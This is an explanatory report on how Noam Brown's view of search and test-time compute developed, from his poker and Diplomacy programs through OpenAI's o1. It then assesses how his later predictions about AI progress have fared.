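# Noam Brown on search and test-time compute: the change of mind and the predictions after o1

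## What did Noam Brown change their mind about?

Noam Brown is a computer scientist at OpenAI who works on reasoning and on systems in which several AI agents interact. Brown worked in algorithmic trading, then researched financial markets at the US Federal Reserve Board, before starting a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University in 2012. There, Brown and their adviser built Libratus and Pluribus, the first programs to defeat top professionals at no-limit poker. Brown and teammates then made Cicero at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. On a personal website, Brown describes Cicero as the first AI to reach human-level performance in the negotiation game Diplomacy. Brown joined OpenAI in 2023 and helped create o1, a language model that works through a question at length before answering it.

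Training compute is the computation used to build a model. For a language model, most of it goes into pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation the finished model uses to answer one question or choose one move.

A driver who takes the same road home every day is following a habit that took effort to form but now takes almost no effort to follow. If roadworks block the bridge, the driver pulls over, guesses at the traffic on two or three detours and picks one. The habit corresponds to what training stores in a model, and the time spent choosing a detour corresponds to test-time compute. Comparing the detours is search, which means working out the consequences of possible actions when making a decision, instead of relying only on a stored policy. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes training as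 "amortized inference" because it lets a model go directly from question to answer without the step-by-step work.

Extra thinking time helps with only some questions. Brown gave two examples in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* in October 2024. Someone who does not know the capital of Bhutan will not work it out even by thinking for two years. More time does help with a Sudoku puzzle, because a solver can try many possibilities and easily recognise the right one. Brown used "reasoning" for problems like Sudoku, while noting that other researchers define the word differently.

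A language model does the extra work mostly by writing out intermediate reasoning before its answer, called a chain of thought. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q\* project* compares this to scratch space, since a model that has written down that 5 plus 6 makes 11 can use the 11 in its next step. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to use a long chain of thought through reinforcement learning, meaning trial and reward. Liu's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, notes on a class Brown taught at Stanford, gives the training objective. For a problem x, the model writes a solution y, a checker or some other signal assigns a reward R(x, y), and training adjusts the model to maximize the expected reward. Often the reward depends only on the final answer, so the model has to learn useful intermediate steps over many attempts.

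Brown has changed their mind about test-time compute twice. The first change came between 2015 and 2017, through work on poker. Brown had spent the early years of their PhD making poker programs about 100 times bigger. Then the program lost a match to professionals, who stopped to think about hard decisions while it acted instantly. Brown calculated that adding search would help about as much as making the model 100,000 times larger, and rebuilt the program around search. By 2021 they no longer doubted the value of search, and the second change was about how soon language models could have something like it.

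### The argument of late 2021

In late 2021, while still at FAIR, Brown had a meal with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist. Sutskever asked how far away Brown thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can do, was, and Brown said it was quite far. Brown retold the conversation in December 2024, in Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI Researcher Noam Brown Unpacks the Full Release of o1*, and again in June 2025, in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. Both accounts were given from memory at least three years later, when Brown knew how things had turned out.

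In 2025, Brown reconstructed the argument, starting with games. In poker, Diplomacy and the cooperative card game Hanabi, thinking before acting had helped as much as making the model a thousand to a hundred thousand times bigger. Language models could respond to almost anything, but they responded at once, and there was no general way to use more computation to get a better answer. Brown thought more pretraining would keep improving them for a few more orders of magnitude. With a quadrillion dollars it might even produce superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, but it would become unaffordable long before then. Superintelligence therefore had to wait for a general reasoning method, which Brown expected to take a long time, more than a decade according to TubeGraph's summary of the December 2024 interview.

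It was not entirely true that language models had no equivalent. Around the time of that meal, OpenAI published a technique for grade-school math problems in which a language model wrote 100 chain-of-thought answers and a second model, a verifier, rated each one. This use of test-time compute helped, but the verifier had to learn to judge one kind of problem, and Brown's complaint was about generality. Cruder methods need no verifier, but their gains soon level off. One is to sample many answers and take the most common, and Liu notes that in an example from Brown's Stanford class, the gains flattened out before 100 samples. So this part of the argument holds up reasonably well if it means that language models had no general equivalent.

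Sutskever agreed with most of it, including that pretraining alone would not be enough. This surprised Brown, since OpenAI had led the way in large-scale pretraining. Unlike Brown, Sutskever thought the missing method might not be that hard to find. Brown did not know then that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on the problem with reinforcement learning and, as Brown later understood it, having some success.

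In June 2025 Brown said they had been "convinced incorrectly" that a general method would take a long time to find. Brown revised only that estimate and did not take back the claims about games or the cost of pretraining. They still held that language models had needed something more.

The written notes that accompany the Latent Space interview credit Sutskever with convincing Brown that reasoning models were closer than Brown had thought. The transcript does not support this. In it, Brown describes Sutskever's opinion but says their own conviction came two years later.

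Brown's experience with games may explain the long estimate, though they have not explicitly made the connection. They had planned to take algorithms that worked in one game and extend them to more and more others, but each extension was hard. Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method in the Go program AlphaGo, works in chess and Go but fails in poker and Diplomacy. Anyone who expected to reach a general method this way had good reason to think it would take a long time. According to TubeGraph, Brown changed their approach after the techniques from poker and Go got the Diplomacy program Cicero to human level but no further, and concluded that it was better to start with a model that was already general, such as a language model, and work out how to scale its test-time compute for everything at once.

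Brown already had long timelines in 2017. In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, an interview posted in May 2026, they recalled telling a Reddit audience at the end of 2017 that they were not very worried about AGI and were more than 90% sure no AI would write a thought-provoking novel within ten years. By 2026 Brown thought that forecast was "not looking great".

### What Brown said in 2023

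Two interviews from early 2023 matter more than the later retellings, because Brown gave them before joining OpenAI and before there was a success to explain. In the first, Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), published on 9 February, they said that researchers were scaling up training and model size while "the inference cost is still fixed". They called how to use extra computation at inference time a big open question. They said the methods for poker and Go had always been fairly specific to their domains, and that anyone who found a truly general method could expect "huge, huge gains".

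Brown put numbers to the argument in April, on the podcast No Priors. They guessed that the largest models of the day had cost about $50 million to train. They thought a $500 million model was likely within a year or two and that a government or a very large company might manage $5 billion, but that $100 billion was unrealistic. That left room to increase spending by perhaps a factor of 100. Brown estimated that AlphaGo's neural network would need to be scaled up far more than that, by 100,000 times, to play as well without search as it did with it. Applied to a $50 million language model, that factor gives a cost of $5 trillion. An answer from the models of the day cost about a penny to produce, and Brown asked what would happen if a model took an hour to answer instead of a second.

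Brown had no method to offer, and when asked which direction was most promising, they called it "the trillion dollar question". They were surprised that an idea as simple as chain of thought worked so well. But they saw it as a replay of the kind of reasoning that people had written down in the training data, and wondered whether a model could improve on the steps as it went.

The 2023 interviews confirm nearly all of the argument that Brown later attributed to the meal with Sutskever: the gains in games, the lack of a general method, and the ceiling on training budgets. They do not confirm Brown's estimate that a general method would take a decade. Brown did tell No Priors that there was "still a long way to go" to general intelligence. But in the same conversation, they said it did not seem crazy that a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859, within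 five years if someone solved reasoning in a truly general way. That is a demanding condition, but five years is still an odd period to name for someone who expects meeting the condition alone to take ten. Either Brown's estimate had already shortened by the spring of 2023, or Brown now describes the "decade" as a firmer estimate than it was. Brown's memory is the only evidence of how large the original error was.

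### From OpenAI to o1

In July 2023 Brown announced on X that they had joined OpenAI and would work on generalizing the methods from games. The post shows what they intended some months before the results that persuaded them it would work. By September they were advertising for engineers to research multi-step reasoning in language models.

Brown's colleague Hunter Lightman had spent most of two and a half years trying to make OpenAI's models better at mathematics. Lightman told Sequoia Capital in October 2024 that their early one-to-one meetings were all about test-time compute. At several points in the project, Lightman said, Brown asked why they did not let the model think for longer. They would try it, and the results would improve.

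The team had been discussing how to get a model to notice a mistake, go back and try another approach, as people naturally do on hard problems. Researchers had built various special-purpose systems for mathematics before they tried, partly as a baseline, just having the model think for longer. Lightman recalled that a model trained with the new method scored higher on mathematics tests than any of the special-purpose systems, and that its chain of thought looked different. When it got stuck, it would write that something was wrong, then step back and look for the right path. Lightman had doubted that a model built to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time would ever do this. Brown said their own moment of conviction came at probably about the same time and for the same reason. The behaviours the team had been trying to design had appeared without being designed, from a method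 that could be scaled up.

Brown dates this to around October 2023 in the December 2024 account and to October or November 2023 in the June 2025 account. Lightman's recollection supports the substance but gives no date. *Why I strong-downvoted*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, collects November 2023 press reports of an OpenAI breakthrough called Q-star and a remark that month by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, about having been in the room for a major advance "in the last couple of weeks". The timing fits, but neither the reports nor the remark mentions Brown's evidence, so they only weakly support the date.

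The method sounds simple, yet Brown had expected it to take a long time. Part of the explanation they gave Latent Space is that it could not have worked much earlier. A pretrained model must reach a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps, and Brown believed the same approach would have gained almost nothing on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. In 2021 Brown had treated pretraining as an approach that would stop producing progress. In Brown's later view, pretraining was also what made extra thinking useful. Besides better base models, Brown credited years of earlier work at OpenAI that had not itself produced a reasoning model.

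Not everyone at OpenAI thought the discovery was so important. The company had been looking for something beyond pretraining, but many of its researchers wanted it for a different reason. They expected to run short of training data before computing power, and hoped reinforcement learning would get more out of the data they had. Brown had told No Priors that it was not clear data was the bottleneck. Both aims led to the same experiments, but they implied different views of what the experiments had found. Researchers also argued about whether the results would carry over to other kinds of problem, and about money, because OpenAI was smaller in 2023 and short of computing power, so any resources for reasoning had to come from other projects.

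Brown, who was on the side that won, gave this account of the dispute in June 2025. Those who argued for caution might describe it differently. Two colleagues at least confirm that confidence was uneven. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Lightman admitted having less conviction than Brown at the start, and Ilge Akkaya, who had joined OpenAI to work on robotics, said the approach had not been obvious to them "for the longest time".

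OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and released a preview version and a smaller model, o1-mini. The full version followed in December. The announcement came a little under three years after the meal with Sutskever and about one year after the evidence that convinced Brown. The company presented o1 as a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before it answers, and hid the raw chain of thought from users, partly for competitive reasons. o1 was much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming, but no better at some other things. Before the launch, staff had debated whether people would be disappointed. Brown worried that the public would judge o1 by what it could do at launch and miss the new way of improving models that it demonstrated.

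A former colleague, whom Brown did not name, left OpenAI for a competing lab after the discovery but before the announcement, thinking that OpenAI was making too much of the reasoning work. When o1 came out, the new employer changed its whole research agenda in response, and the colleague told Brown that perhaps the reasoning work was a big deal after all.

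## How much was search worth in poker, Go and Diplomacy?

Research labs used to enter their poker programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. In *RL for LLMs*, slides for a 2026 Stanford class, Brown recalls that it became a contest over who could scale up their models the most. Carnegie Mellon's entry, Tartanian7, won in 2014, and the team built its next program, Claudico, on top of it. Brown and his adviser, Tuomas Sandholm, report in *Claudico* (2015) that more than a million core-hours on a supercomputer went into the new program. A core-hour is one processor core running for an hour.

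In 2015 Claudico played four leading professionals at heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, shared cards appear over four rounds of betting, and a player may bet anything up to their whole stack. Over 80,000 hands, Claudico lost an average of 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand, is the standard unit for poker win rates.

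Brown described Claudico's defeat in an October 2024 TED talk, which VoiceTube transcribed. Claudico had practised on almost a trillion hands, whereas a professional might play ten million in a lifetime. But it acted in about 10 milliseconds, while the professionals sometimes took minutes.

### How Libratus played

Heads-up no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so no program can work out a strategy for every one in advance. Brown and Sandholm described their program Libratus in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* in January 2018. Libratus started from a blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game.

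To compute the blueprint, the developers first shrank the game. They kept only some bet sizes, so that a bet of $101 might count as $100, and they grouped similar hands into "buckets" that share one strategy. A king-high flush and a queen-high flush could go in the same bucket. For the last betting round, they sorted 2.4 billion possibilities into 1.25 million buckets. Libratus then played this smaller game against itself. After a practice hand, it worked out what other actions would have earned. If calling won $50 and raising would have won $100, it added 50 to its "regret" for not raising, and raised more often in future. Over many hands, the average of its play approaches an equilibrium strategy for the smaller game, which no opponent can beat on average.

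Libratus mostly followed the blueprint for the first two betting rounds. From the third round on, it used subgame solving. It built a more detailed model of the rest of the game that treated each hand separately, and solved that model during play.

Unlike a chess program, a poker program can't analyse the current position without considering positions that never arose. Brown and Sandholm (2017) show why with a coin game in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. Player 1 sees how the coin landed and can sell it, gaining 50 cents if it landed heads and losing 50 cents if it landed tails. If Player 1 keeps it, Player 2 guesses how it landed, and Player 1 loses a dollar if the guess is right and wins a dollar if it is wrong. Player 2 does best by guessing tails 75% of the time. Keeping the coin is then worth as much as selling it, whichever way it landed, and Player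 1 averages zero. If the sale values are swapped, Player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time, although the guessing game is unchanged.

Brown's talk doesn't mention that earlier poker programs also searched during play. They assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint up to that point. An opponent can exploit this assumption by playing differently, so researchers call the method unsafe. Libratus instead solved a modified subgame in which the opponent, with each hand they might hold, could play on or take a payment equal to the blueprint's estimate of that hand's value. It looked for a strategy that made playing on no better than taking the payment. How well this protects Libratus depends on the accuracy of the estimates. If they are wrong by at most Δ, a perfect opponent can gain at most 2Δ more than against the best strategy available for those subgames.

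If an opponent bet an amount that was missing from the model, Libratus solved the subgame again with that bet included. Older programs rounded the bet to a size already in the model. In a small test game, solving again instead of rounding reduced exploitability from 146.5 to 11.9 big blinds per 100 hands. Exploitability is how much more a strategy loses to its worst possible opponent than an equilibrium strategy would.

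Libratus also repaired its blueprint overnight. It looked for bet sizes that the professionals often used in the first betting round and that were far from any in its model, then computed responses to some of them and added these to the blueprint. Sandholm told Fortune (2017) that the program worked on the biggest and most frequently exploited holes.

### The 2017 match

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in the two-player game. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands and beat each of them. In the TED talk, Brown said the betting odds had started at about 4 to 1 against Libratus. By the eighth day, people could bet only on which human would lose the least.

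The swing from Claudico's loss of 9.1 to Libratus's win of 14.7 overstates the effect of search, because Libratus also had about three times the training compute, a faster training algorithm and the nightly repairs. Brown and Sandholm's tests against Baby Tartanian8, which won the 2016 competition, isolate the effect of search better. Libratus lost by 0.8 ± 1.5 big blinds per 100 hands when it played from the blueprint alone, and won by 6.3 ± 2.8 with full subgame solving.

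So search added about 7 big blinds per 100 hands, or 4.5 compared with a version of the blueprint that left out rarely chosen actions. Both figures have wide margins of error, but they are large for the annual competition, where Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs by only 1.2 and 2.4 big blinds per 100 hands.

Brown reports in *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games* that training Libratus took 3 million core-hours, or about $100,000, and that it ran on 1,200 cores during play. Running those cores round the clock for 20 days would take 576,000 core-hours (1,200 × 24 × 20), about a fifth of the training total. At the same price per core-hour, that would cost about $19,000, or 16 cents a hand. This was a good bargain, but ten times as much search would have cost more than training.

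### Where the 100,000-fold figure comes from

In the TED talk, Brown said the 100,000-fold gain came from 20 seconds of thinking in a hand, and that matching it would also have meant training the bigger model 100,000 times longer. Brown and his colleagues at first thought the result was a bug. His 2026 slides include a plot of scaling in "a medium-sized poker game" and cite the 2017 paper on subgame solving, so the 100,000-fold figure probably comes from that paper's experiments.

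For those experiments, Brown and Sandholm used three reduced versions of hold'em, small enough for them to calculate exploitability exactly. Two of the games stop after the second betting round (the flop), and one stops after the third (the turn). Brown and Sandholm solved each game with different numbers of buckets, then measured exploitability with and without subgame solving. The table converts their results to big blinds per 100 hands and, for subgame solving, shows the method that generally did best. Lower numbers are better.

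| Game | Search? | 200 buckets | 2,000 buckets | Most buckets tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop game | No | 8.87 | 3.74 | 0.91 (30,000) |
| Small flop game | Yes | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.17 (30,000) |
| Large flop game | No | 28.37 | 16.52 | 4.14 (30,000) |
| Large flop game | Yes | 4.91 | 3.72 | 0.88 (30,000) |
| Turn game | No | 68.46 | 46.51 | 34.55 (20,000) |
| Turn game | Yes | 11.33 | 8.32 | 7.07 (20,000) |

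In the flop games, adding search to a program with 200 buckets helped almost as much as giving it 150 times as many buckets (30,000). The kind of search mattered too. In the large flop game with 30,000 buckets, the unsafe method made the program much worse, raising its exploitability from 4.14 without search to 39.68.

Only the turn game results could produce a figure like 100,000. In that game, 200 buckets with search easily beat 20,000 without it, so search was worth much more than a 100-fold increase in buckets, though how much more can only be extrapolated. Without search, each tenfold increase in buckets cut exploitability by roughly 30%. If that rate continued, the 200-bucket program would need about 180,000 times as many buckets without search to match its result with search.

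But the trend cannot continue indefinitely. The turn game has about 55 million distinct situations for each sequence of bets, and a program with a separate bucket for each situation could in principle play a perfect equilibrium strategy, leaving nothing to exploit. That is 276,000 times as many buckets as a program with 200 has, but only about 2,800 times as many as a program with 20,000. Search therefore cannot have been worth a 100,000-fold increase in buckets to the larger program, even though it cut exploitability by about the same proportion for both.

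So 100,000 is a plausible extrapolation for a very coarse model in one reduced game. It doesn't establish a general ratio between thinking and training. The table also measures model size, in buckets, so it can't confirm the 20-second figure or the claim about training 100,000 times longer.

Brown has not always tied the number to poker, and in April 2023 applied it to AlphaGo. In June 2025, Brown gave Latent Space a range of a thousand to a hundred thousand for poker and two other games. That range fits the poker evidence better than the single figure, though the flop games fall below even its lower end.

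Brown's underlying view predates all of these statements. Brown discussed search in a December 2022 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Noam Brown*. According to Summify's summary of the interview, also titled *Noam Brown*, Brown considered search underestimated and essential to superhuman play, and named it as a key improvement between the 2015 defeat and the 2017 win.

### Planning only a few moves ahead

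Libratus solved subgames all the way to the end of the hand, which takes a lot of computation. A chess program instead looks perhaps ten moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is, and works backwards from there. This is called depth-limited search, and hidden information makes it harder.

Brown explains the difficulty in his slides with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. When both players do this, all three choices are worth zero on average. A search that stops after the first player's choice and uses those zero values will rate playing rock 80% of the time and the others 10% each as equally good. But an opponent who always played paper against that strategy would win an average of 0.6 points a round.

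Brown solved this by giving each stopping point several values, one for each of several ways the opponent might play from there. The lopsided strategy then scores badly, because the opponent can pick the continuation that works best against it. Pluribus, Brown's program for six-player poker, used depth-limited search. In June 2019 it played 10,000 hands against 15 top professionals, five at a time, and won with more than 95% statistical confidence. It won even though an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing when there are more than two players.

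Pluribus cost less than $150 to train and ran on 28 cores, while Libratus had cost about $100,000 and needed 1,200 cores. According to Summify, depth-limited search was the key to this reduction, though Brown's improvements to the training algorithms may also have contributed. On one toy problem, a new version took 970 training rounds to settle on the right action, compared with 471,407 for an older one.

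### Planning with people in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. A player needs allies, so a program has to persuade people as well as choose good moves. Cicero divided this work between a planner and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The planner chose Cicero's moves and the moves to seek from the other players. The language model then wrote messages to match these intended moves, and filters checked the messages for nonsense, possible harm and lies.

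Cicero was the first of these programs to combine planning with a language model, but the planning happened outside the language model. The planner also needed realistic predictions of how people behave. According to Summify, a program trained rigorously on a two-player version of Diplomacy did terribly in a game with six humans because it could not predict how they would act.

Brown gave Imbue a hypothetical example of two models of human behaviour that predict what a driver will do. The first is right 99% of the time, but its mistakes are predictions that the driver will drive off a bridge. The second is right only 98% of the time, but its mistakes are about which indicator the driver will use. Brown preferred the second. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how useful a model is for planning, because a planner may act on the rare prediction that is disastrously wrong.

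Cicero is good evidence that planning can be useful alongside a language model. It is much weaker evidence for putting Diplomacy in the thousand-to-hundred-thousand range, because the planner and the language model did different jobs. A larger language model without a planner would have been a different kind of program, and we can't tell from Cicero's success how large it would have had to be to play as well.

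### Go and Hex

DeepMind tested its Go program AlphaGo Zero, which Brown did not work on, with and without search. Brown said in the TED talk that the program could beat any human by a huge margin when it had a couple of minutes to think, but was much worse than top humans when it had to move instantly. Both tests used the same trained network, so the difference shows the effect of search more clearly than a comparison between Claudico and Libratus can.

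Brown also cited a 2021 paper, apparently Andy Jones's study of the board game Hex, which examined how far thinking can substitute for training. By Brown's account, ten times more thinking helped roughly as much as ten times more training. At that rate, going from 10 milliseconds to 20 seconds of thinking would be worth 2,000 times more training, much less than the poker claim implies. The comparison is inexact, however, because Claudico spent its 10 milliseconds mostly looking up a stored answer, and the first bit of search may help far more than later additions.

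Even if multiplying thinking by ten improves a model no more than multiplying training by ten, the extra thinking can be cheaper. In the talk, Brown used figures close to $100 million for training a language model and a penny for answering a question. At those prices, ten times as much training would add $900 million, while ten times as much thinking would add 9 cents per answer. Thinking would be cheaper until the model had answered about 10 billion questions.

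### What made search possible

Poker, Go and Hex have fixed rules and a clear score, so a program can calculate what a move leads to and which result is better. Brown's poker methods also relied on the hidden information being small enough to list. A deck of 52 cards contains 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 possible two-card hands, and Libratus could estimate a value for each one its opponent might hold.

Diplomacy has fixed rules and a clear winner, but the hidden information includes what six other people intend to do. Cicero's developers could not list every possible intention, so they used records of human games to predict how people would behave. A poker program can count its chips at the end of a hand, but many of the things people ask a language model for, such as essays, have no clear score.

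## What did Brown predict after o1, and what happened?

Brown has made many public predictions since o1 came out, on X, on stage and in podcast interviews. Most are about direction, such as whether progress would continue, and few have a number or a deadline. The table lists the main ones. Brown didn't describe the forecast in the last row until September 2026, when it was already out of date.

| When and where | Prediction | What would count as success | What happened | Verdict |
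|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, X | Future models would think for hours, days or even weeks | A model usefully working that long on one problem | Hours by July 2025; 88 hours in September 2026 | Right for hours and days |
| October 2024, TED talk | AI would not plateau | Large gains on hard tests over the next two years | Large gains in mathematics and in paid freelance work | Right |
| December 2024, Unsupervised Learning | The remaining research problems were easier than those already solved | No agreed measure | Fast progress, but no way to compare difficulty | Too vague |
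| December 2024, X | The trajectory from o1 to o3 would continue | Later models improving on o3 at a similar pace | Mathematical Olympiad gold seven months later | Right |
| June 2025, interview | Within a year, models would do many kinds of remote work | Professional-standard work in many occupations by June 2026 | About a fifth of freelance projects in autumn 2026 | Too vague; wrong on a strict reading |
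| June 2025, Latent Space | Scale would wash away scaffolds and routers | Developers no longer needing them | OpenAI launched a router in 2025 and offered developers a scaffold in 2026 | Too vague, with no deadline |
| July 2025, X | AI was close to contributing substantially to science | An important new result within a year or two | An important disproof in May 2026, and more after it | Right |
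| Recalled in September 2026 | AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in about 2028 | A solution in roughly that year | A solution in September 2026 | Too cautious |

### Longer thinking and continued progress

When OpenAI announced o1, Brown wrote on X that it thought for seconds and that the company aimed for later versions to think for hours, days or even weeks. This was partly a plan rather than a prediction, since OpenAI decides how long its models run. But extra time helps only if a model keeps making progress, which was far from certain in 2024.

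Models' reasoning times reached hours within a year. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview from July 2025, the host said that the time models spent reasoning about mathematics had gone from a tenth of a minute to about a hundred minutes, a thousandfold increase in a year. Reasoning times reached days in September 2026, when 10,000 copies of an OpenAI model worked on one problem for 88 hours. They wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each. If all of them ran throughout, that is about 41 tokens a second per copy, so each copy was itself working for days.

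According to TubeGraph, Brown also said in December 2024 that test-time compute was at the stage pretraining had reached with GPT-2, and predicted that people would pay millions of dollars to solve an important problem. Going from a penny an answer to a million dollars is an increase of eight orders of magnitude. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted in September 2026 would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The successful attempt's share would be about $6.5 million. OpenAI's own costs are unknown, but at list prices the successful attempt exceeded a million dollars less than two years after Brown's prediction.

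Brown's claim that AI would not plateau was more contentious at the time than it looks now. Within weeks of the TED talk, several news organisations reported that the leading labs were getting smaller gains from bigger pretraining runs. But scores rose sharply on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished, very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved about 2% of them, and OpenAI reported 25% for o3 when it announced the model on 20 December 2024. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, noted in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the best models had reached 94% by September 2026.

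On the day of the o3 announcement, Brown pointed out that o1 was only three months old and said there was every reason to expect the trajectory to continue. However, progress was slower than the announcement suggested. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10% on FrontierMath in a test by Epoch AI, the research institute behind the benchmark. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the announced o3 had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. The released version scored 53% at its medium setting. It was a different, cheaper version, and the announced scores had relied on much more test-time compute.

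Anyone who judged the trend by the announcement alone would have overestimated what customers would soon get. But the trend continued, and in July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal.

It is harder to judge Brown's remark that the remaining research problems were easier than the ones researchers had already solved. Progress sped up afterwards, which fits the remark, but more researchers and more computing power could also explain that. The judgment also depends on which problems Brown meant. In September 2026, Brown said they still did not know how to tell whether a highly capable model was aligned, meaning that it reliably pursued the goals its developers intended. If Brown's remark included that problem, at least one of the remaining problems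 has turned out to be very hard.

### Remote work, scaffolds and routers

In June 2025 Brown expected models to be doing many kinds of remote work within a year. The best available test is the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025), which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two slightly older models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

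Brown's deadline fell between those two dates, in June 2026. Since leading models from around September 2026 still failed about four projects in five, the best models in June probably did no better. So the prediction was wrong if Brown meant complete projects at a professional standard. If they meant that models would do useful pieces of work in many occupations, it was probably right but not very demanding.

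Before reasoning models, developers had built elaborate scaffolds, software that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning. Brown told Latent Space that reasoning models had made these scaffolds unnecessary, and that the extra software often made their results worse. On that basis, Brown expected newer scaffolds to be "washed away by scale" as better models replaced them, along with routers, which send easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model.

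Brown even opposed testing OpenAI's models on the game Pokémon with a scaffold, preferring to let o3 do badly without one and then improve the model. But Brown accepted that scaffolds and routers were useful at the time, and said they could be wrong about routers. Brown's practical advice was only that developers shouldn't spend six months building something they might have to throw away six months later.

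Two months after the interview, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router. The company said it planned to combine the fast and slow models into one, as Brown had described. In December 2025 it turned off automatic routing for free users and made the fast model their default, but not because a single model had made the router unnecessary.

The evidence on scaffolds is mixed. At an OpenAI event in March 2026, one speaker said that more reliable models had made it possible to "do away with a lot of the scaffolding". But Lin (2026) reports in *OpenAI Has Just Made Multi-Agent a Product*, an article in Chinese, that OpenAI opened its own scaffold to outside developers in September 2026. According to Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, a summary of a Brown interview, GPT-5.5 could also reproduce a major mathematical result with enough scaffolding and computation.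 If so, a scaffold could still make up for a weaker model in 2026.

The kind of scaffold changed. In many systems, a coordinating agent divides up the work and sends tasks to other agents. Brown objects that two agents with similar tasks usually can't talk to each other (translated into Chinese in Cheng, 2026, *The Latest Interview with OpenAI's Father of Reasoning*). An agent that doesn't understand its task has to return it unfinished or guess. Brown's team instead gave agents a few basic tools, chiefly a way to send messages, and let them organise themselves. This approach still uses some scaffolding, but much less.

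### From Olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis

After the Olympiad result, Brown wrote that AI was close to contributing substantially to scientific discovery. The mathematician Daniel Litt doubted that the medal showed this. In a July 2025 comment that Willison (2025) reposted, Litt noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt said it was "obviously not" clear that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was on the horizon, but allowed that the obstacles might be overcome soon.

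The first clear success came ten months later, in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946. The conjecture set a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), Litt called the result impressive but said that models still struggle to build theories and find the right questions.

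The next result concerned one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", developing a point where the equations break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its 10,000 agents had found such a blowup, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and verifying the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

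The agents' example needs a smooth outside force to push the fluid. The official statement of the problem allows this, but Scientific American reports that some mathematicians may see it as a loophole, since it is unclear whether the method could work without the force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster insisted that the key ideas belong to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. These disputes about credit and how much of the question is settled hardly affect Brown's prediction, which was only that AI would make a substantial contribution.

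Brown has repeatedly asked what people would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, to argue that an expensive answer could be worth the money. The question should not count as a forecast, but a proof did arrive in November 2026, with help from Claude, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes it as a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which includes the original. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and OpenAI released its own proof of the same result later that day.

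These results strengthen the case for Brown's July 2025 prediction because they show that more than one company made this progress. However, they are all in mathematics, where a computer can check an answer without waiting for an experiment.

### The tenfold-a-year rule

Brown's most precise forecast was that AI models would solve problems that take people about ten times longer each year. Brown explained this rule in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Noam Brown – Agent swarms, alignment, & recursive self-improvement* (2026), an interview published on 17 September. Xu (2026), in *88 Hours Equal 4,000 Years of One Person's Thinking*, a Chinese account of the interview, gives the steps. A person needs about 5 seconds for a grade-school problem from the GSM8K test, about 1 minute for a problem from the harder MATH test, about 10 minutes for one from the AIME, a contest for strong American school students,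 and about 100 minutes for an Olympiad problem.

Starting from the Olympiad gold in July 2025, the rule says that after *y* years models can solve problems that take a person 100 × 10^*y* minutes:

| Date | Human time under the rule | Full-time work at 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 100 minutes | Less than a morning |
| July 2026 | 17 hours | About two days |
| July 2027 | 167 hours | About a month |
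| July 2028 | 1,667 hours | About ten months |
| July 2029 | 16,667 hours | About eight years |

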